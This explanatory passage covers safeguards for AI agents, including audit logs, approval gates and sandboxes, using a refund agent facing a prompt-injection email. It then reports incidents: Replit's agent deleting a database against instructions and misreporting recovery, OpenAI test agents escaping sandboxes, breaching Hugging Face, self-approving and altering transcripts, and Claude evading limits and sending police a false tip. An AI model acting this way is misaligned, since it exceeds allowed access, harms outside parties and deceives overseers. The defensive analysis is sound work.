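The decision and the result need separate entries because, as *HGC* points out, a record authorising an attempt is not evidence that the software sent the request. The result should also come from the bank. *Right to History* (2026) requires each record to include hashes of the action's input and output, but its software accepts these hashes from the agent without checking that they match real content, so a record can be preserved intact and still contain a false report.

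### Hash chains

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. If rᵢ is the i-th record and H is a hash function, the software stores

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

with each record. Suppose someone changes record 200 from 1,500 euros to 150. The stored h₂₀₀ no longer matches, and correcting it makes h₂₀₁ wrong, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor finds the change by recomputing the chain.

A person who controls the whole log can recompute every hash after changing a record, or delete the last few records and leave a valid shorter chain. The shop should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as its accountant. If anyone later rewrites the earlier records, the hash will no longer match the accountant's copy. The chain also can't reveal that a record is missing if the software never wrote it, as happened in Jing's log when several processes wrote at once. The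 auditor has to compare the log with the bank's statement to find missing payments.

An operator could also invent an approval before adding it to the chain. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, notes that an approval is typically a click stored in a database its operator can change. It proposes that the approver sign the exact action with a key only they hold. The signature proves that someone used the approver's key, but not that the approver read the request.

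### Why the log doesn't explain the model's choice

When an ordinary program rejects a refund request, an engineer can rerun the same version of the code on the logged input and find the condition that caused the rejection. Audit logs suit such programs because the reason for a decision is in the code, so the log only has to record the code version and the input.

With a language model, the same records reproduce the situation but not necessarily the decision, because the model may answer differently the second time, as restored agents often do. Even an identical answer wouldn't show which sentence in the prompt led to it, because no line of code corresponds to the choice. The log can include the model's explanation, but that is also generated text and may be a rationalisation.

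An investigator can still use a complete record to test a suspected cause. If the shop suspects that a hidden line in an email caused a payment, it can run the same model 100 times with the line and 100 times without it. If the model requests the payment 80 times with the line and twice without it, the line very probably caused the payment. This test requires the full text of the prompt, since a hash can only confirm that a saved copy is genuine. Because that text includes customers' emails, the shop must decide how long to keep them.

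### How many companies have these controls

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reported that 70% of organisations let AI do things that would have required human approval a year earlier, and that 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. The article's summary overstates the first finding by saying that 70% let agents act "without human sign-off". A company that stopped requiring approval for one kind of decision but kept it for all others would be part of the 70%.

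Both figures come from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets, published by Illumio (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits when companies worry about what their agents can reach. The survey doesn't establish how many organisations still require sign-off.

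Other surveys have different results because they cover different work. In an undated survey by Darktrace, another security company, 70% of security professionals said the AI in their security operations could act with human approval, and 14% said it could act independently. For each of five types of AI, 54% to 59% of the 3,600 business decision-makers in a Vanson Bourne survey said it could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

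The evidence on auditing is more consistent. In Illumio's survey, 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI accesses their data and systems, but only 49% could audit every action. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, reports a separate survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions and that 53% of engineers log agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens. If the shop's agent used the supervisor's login, the log would show the supervisor both proposing and approving Ben's refund, and nobody could tell afterwards whether a person had reviewed it.

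## The controls combined in one system, and what recent incidents show

Suppose the shop builds all of these controls into one system, and Ben tries to cheat the shop. He emails that his 150-euro coffee machine, order 4502, leaks, though it works perfectly. He also hides a line in the email telling the agent to refund his three other orders to a new bank account.

### One dishonest refund, step by step

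The shop's software verifies Ben's identity and matches the email to the order. The refund then goes through seven steps:

1. **Isolated reading.** A model without tools reads the email and answers one question: does the customer report damage? The refund agent receives only the answer "yes", so the hidden line never reaches a model that can request a payment. Ben's lie gets through, because he does report damage.
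2. **State machine.** If the agent requests the payment immediately, the software refuses, because a 150-euro refund can't reach "paid" without passing through "approved". But the route for damaged goods is open to Ben, whether or not the machine leaks.
3. **Runtime monitor.** Had Ben sent two emails asking for 75 euros each, both tickets would have stayed below the approval limit. The monitor adds up refunds on the same order, so it would have sent the second one to the supervisor. It has nothing to add to a first false claim.
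4. **Permission policy.** The gate compares the proposal with the order database. It would refuse 1,500 euros, another customer's order or a new bank account, but it allows 150 euros to the card that paid for order 4502.
5. **Approval.** The supervisor sees a request that ordinary code has filled in, with Ben's email next to it. This is the only step at which anyone can doubt the leak, and a supervisor who has already read 50 claims that morning may not.
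6. **Payment.** The software saves the amount, the card and an idempotency key before it contacts the bank. If the connection drops, it sends the same request again and the bank pays only once. A refund that should never have happened also goes out exactly once.
7. **Log.** The log stops nothing. It lets an auditor find out later who approved the refund and what was on the screen at the time.

Ben's instruction fails at the first step, while his lie passes every automatic check. The shop can make the lie less profitable by relying less on the customer's word. If it pays only after the carrier has scanned a returned parcel, Ben has to give up a working coffee machine to get his money. (He could send a box of bricks, so somebody should open it.)

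This design leaves the agent few decisions. In their survey of attacks and defences, Kim and colleagues rate how flexible agents are on seven dimensions: input trust, access to sensitive data, workflow, actions, memory, tools and user interface. They find that more flexibility generally gives attackers more opportunities. The refund agent is in the middle of the scale for workflow, tools and memory, because a developer fixes its steps and tools and it forgets each ticket after handling it. It is at the flexible end for inputs and actions, because it handles strangers' emails and pays out money. The shop can't choose who writes to it, so it limits the agent's flexibility on the dimensions it can control.

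### What each control assumes

| Control | Failure it guards against | Assumption | How a model breaks it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machine | Skipped steps and forbidden routes | The developer knows the steps, and events are reliable | A wrong label sends the ticket down a permitted but wrong branch | Choose branches from records, and recheck the facts before payment |
| Runtime monitor | Actions in the wrong order or too often | The recorded events really happened | The model reports a confirmation that nobody gave | Take events from the bank, the database or the customer |
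| Workflow engine | Lost or repeated work after a crash | A restarted step makes the same request | The model rewrites the request, which then looks new | Save the request and its key before acting |
| Least privilege | Damage from mistakes and break-ins | The owner can list the program's needs in advance | The needs depend on the task and on what the model reads | Fixed limits, short-lived tokens and approval for anything extra |
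| Privilege separation | Untrusted input controlling sensitive permissions | Whatever crosses the boundary is only data | The model follows instructions inside the data | Pass a yes or no, or a labelled value, instead of free text |
| Separation of duties | One party completing a fraud alone | The parties have different interests and make independent errors | Two agents share a model, a context or a goal | Use code, outside records or a person as the second party |
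| Approval gate | Costly actions that nobody has judged | An attentive person sees the real action | The model writes a misleading summary or asks too often | Have code describe the action, and ask less often |
| Audit log | Disputes about what happened and why | The code and the input explain the decision | The model's choice has no line of code behind it | Keep full prompts and versions where the agent can't change them |

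The repairs make the system less flexible. For example, an agent that may pass on only a yes or no can't mention that the customer also reported a smell of burning.

### When controls get in each other's way

Each control can work correctly and the whole system can still fail. Let N be the operations a job needs, G the operations the policy gate allows, and S those the sandbox allows. The agent can do the job only if

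N ⊆ G ∩ S.

Jing's system broke this condition in folders that its gate allowed but its sandbox blocked. One solution is to generate both sets of rules from a single file. The shop should also run ordinary refunds through the complete system before using it, since testing the gate and the sandbox separately won't reveal a mismatch between them.

Retries cause a less obvious conflict. Suppose the bank refunds Ben but the confirmation gets lost, so the software sends the request again. Three controls can now refuse it:

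- The executor finds that the payment has already used the single-use approval.
- The gate allows at most the price paid minus earlier refunds, which is now zero.
- The monitor finds an earlier refund on the same order.

All three controls apply their rules correctly, but the ticket stays at "approved" even though Ben has his money. An employee who notices the stuck ticket might pay him again by hand. To avoid this, all three controls need to check the idempotency key. A request with the same key, amount and card is the same payment, so the approval still covers it and the earlier refund doesn't block it. The bank then returns the original result and the ticket can close.

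Time limits can also conflict. A payment token that lasts ten minutes will have expired if the supervisor answers the next morning, so the shop should issue the token after the approval. If the bank is offline for an hour, the software needs a new token but should reuse the saved request.

A monitor can block the only transition out of a state. In the shop's original state machine, the only transition from "approved" is to "paid". If another clerk has meanwhile refunded Ben 50 euros, the monitor refuses the payment of 150, and the agent has no permitted action left. It may repeat the request until it reaches its step limit, or look for another way to finish. Every state before payment should therefore have a transition to "with staff".

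Wrong refusals also accumulate across controls. If five controls each wrongly block 2% of honest refund requests, independently of one another, about 960 of 10,000 honest customers would be wrongly refused by at least one. The shop could lower this number by sending doubtful cases to staff, but that would add to the queue that already wears out the supervisor.

An audit log also works against least privilege because it holds full prompts, which together contain more personal data than any single agent is allowed to read. The agent's software should be able to add records to the log but not read or change them.

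### AgentSandbox as a combined design

AgentSandbox, by Zhang and colleagues, combines several controls to protect a user's personal data. It has a persistent agent, temporary agents, a fixed firewall and two components that check data inside the system. A data minimiser decides what the persistent agent may pass to a temporary one, and the system can ask the user for a reason if releasing something seems unjustified. A response filter checks the temporary agent's answer before the persistent agent uses it.

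This is defence in depth, meaning that several layers protect the same thing in case one fails. If the minimiser releases too much, for example, the firewall can still block the leak.

The minimiser, temporary agent and response filter layers all follow learned prompts, so they may fail together if they run on the same model.

OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) 1.0 is stricter. It requires application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to make access decisions. Under that rule, AgentSandbox's firewall would qualify as an access control, but a minimiser that relies on a model following a prompt probably would not.

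AgentSandbox also assumes an honest user dealing with dishonest outside services, whereas the shop has to protect itself from its own customers. The system's five components don't include a count of earlier refunds or a saved payment request. The shop could use AgentSandbox's temporary agents so that nothing in Ben's email affects the next ticket, but it would still need its other controls.

Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers and reports published between 2023 and October 2025, and counted 60 that proposed defences and 51 that proposed attacks. These counts don't show whether companies turn on such defences everywhere an agent runs.

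### Replit's agent deletes a database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a project belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin reported that he had told the agent to make no further changes. He also said the agent had wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

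These public statements show that the agent had enough access to destroy live data and that an instruction did not stop it. The fixes suggest which controls were missing. Least privilege would have kept the agent's credentials away from the live database, and a policy gate could have enforced the freeze on changes. The agent's own account of why it acted is much weaker evidence.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

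A year later, agents got past much stronger controls. In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

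According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes which safeguards were missing or too weak. The table combines these accounts.

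| Control | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Insufficient | Agents escaped through a service they had permission to use |
| Least privilege | Too broad by design | Many runs shared one credential for that service |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | Absent | OpenAI used it in other settings but not in these tests |
| Safeguards from OpenAI's products | Absent | OpenAI left them off to measure the models' full abilities |
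| Human response to alerts | Insufficient | Staff let a test continue after an early alert |
| Audit record | Insufficient | Agents altered parts of some transcripts |

OpenAI itself describes the weaknesses in the sandbox, monitoring, product safeguards and response. But treating the shared credential as a failure of least privilege, and the altered transcripts as a failure of auditing, is an inference.

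**The sandbox** had an exception for an internal package service, which the agents could contact because some tasks require software packages. The service had internet access, and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws to make it send requests for them. This made the service a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. OpenAI had tested the sandbox without finding these flaws.

In May, agents in training runs had already used the shared credential to leave each other notes in the package service, and they didn't need to exploit a flaw to do it. A separate credential for each run, limited to downloading packages, might have prevented those notes. It would not necessarily have prevented the July message board, since METR found that agents could post there with the minimal permissions for installing packages.

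The alerts worked better than the response. On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. In early July, after the package service failed, OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the known weaknesses. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents had a new message board by the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response had not understood the significance of the earlier message board.

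### A dead end and a false approval

Many of the agents had no legitimate way to finish their tasks. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks among ExploitGym's 898 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had a task that was unintentionally impossible. They were in a similar position to a refund agent stuck at "approved", but were much better at finding another way out. OpenAI now trains models to report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop.

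The agents also gave each other permission. One noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. An approval gate would have rejected the message because it came from a peer with no authority to approve anything. The models' own judgement led other agents to refuse to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data, but this didn't protect Hugging Face.

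Some agents also worked to disguise their records, because they wrongly believed the scoring software would check how they had obtained their answers. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful alterations, all small. An investigator therefore can't treat a transcript as complete evidence if the agent could influence what went into it.

### What the investigations establish

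METR had good but limited access. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The intrusion into OpenAI's systems was outside METR's scope, so the description of it relies on OpenAI's account.

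OpenAI and METR describe the motive slightly differently. OpenAI names agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause, while METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to find out how the scoring software worked. The same controls should have stopped it in either case.

Claims about what would have prevented the attack are less certain than the record of what happened. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who received the June alert let the run continue.

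OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. These controls mostly influence the model rather than confine it, and among tens of thousands of agents, a few could still misbehave. In July, a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others.

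One lesson in the technical report is that controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack should not depend on one another. OpenAI has since built network controls designed so that one compromised service can't by itself give an agent internet access. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also requires monitoring of their reasoning in all training and tests where they use tools.

In June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to the people on call.

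### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, in which its model Claude took actions on outside systems during tests and internal work. Anthropic groups them into four kinds:

- Claude used a basic flaw in some software to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
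- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It evaded limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and Anthropic informed the department on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

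Anthropic's report shows the kinds of action involved and that government websites were among those affected. Anthropic itself judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It withheld many details, partly at the request of the organisations involved, so the following diagnosis is partly inference.

The form submission seems to have lacked an approval gate. Sending a form to the police is easy to recognise as an action with consequences, and software could have held it until a person approved it. The fetch tool had limits, but they were insufficient. Mediation was probably incomplete, with software checking the request Claude wrote but not fully checking where it led. The data behind a token or fee is a problem of authority, because being able to reach data doesn't mean its owner has agreed. A shop's agent could make the same mistake with a supplier's price list.

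Before the October report, Anthropic had introduced a control for a related problem. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, the software blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also searched records of its recent tests and found several misconfigured sandboxes. Models had used the misconfigurations, but none had compromised an outside system as a result.

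That classifier would probably miss some of the cases in the October report, because opening a website is neither an escape nor unexpected in a test that allows web access. The harm comes from what the model does on the site. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a blunter response, removing web access altogether. This is the simplest application of least privilege, and it works without anyone judging which forms are sensitive. However, the tests then can't show how Claude behaves on the live web, where customers use it.
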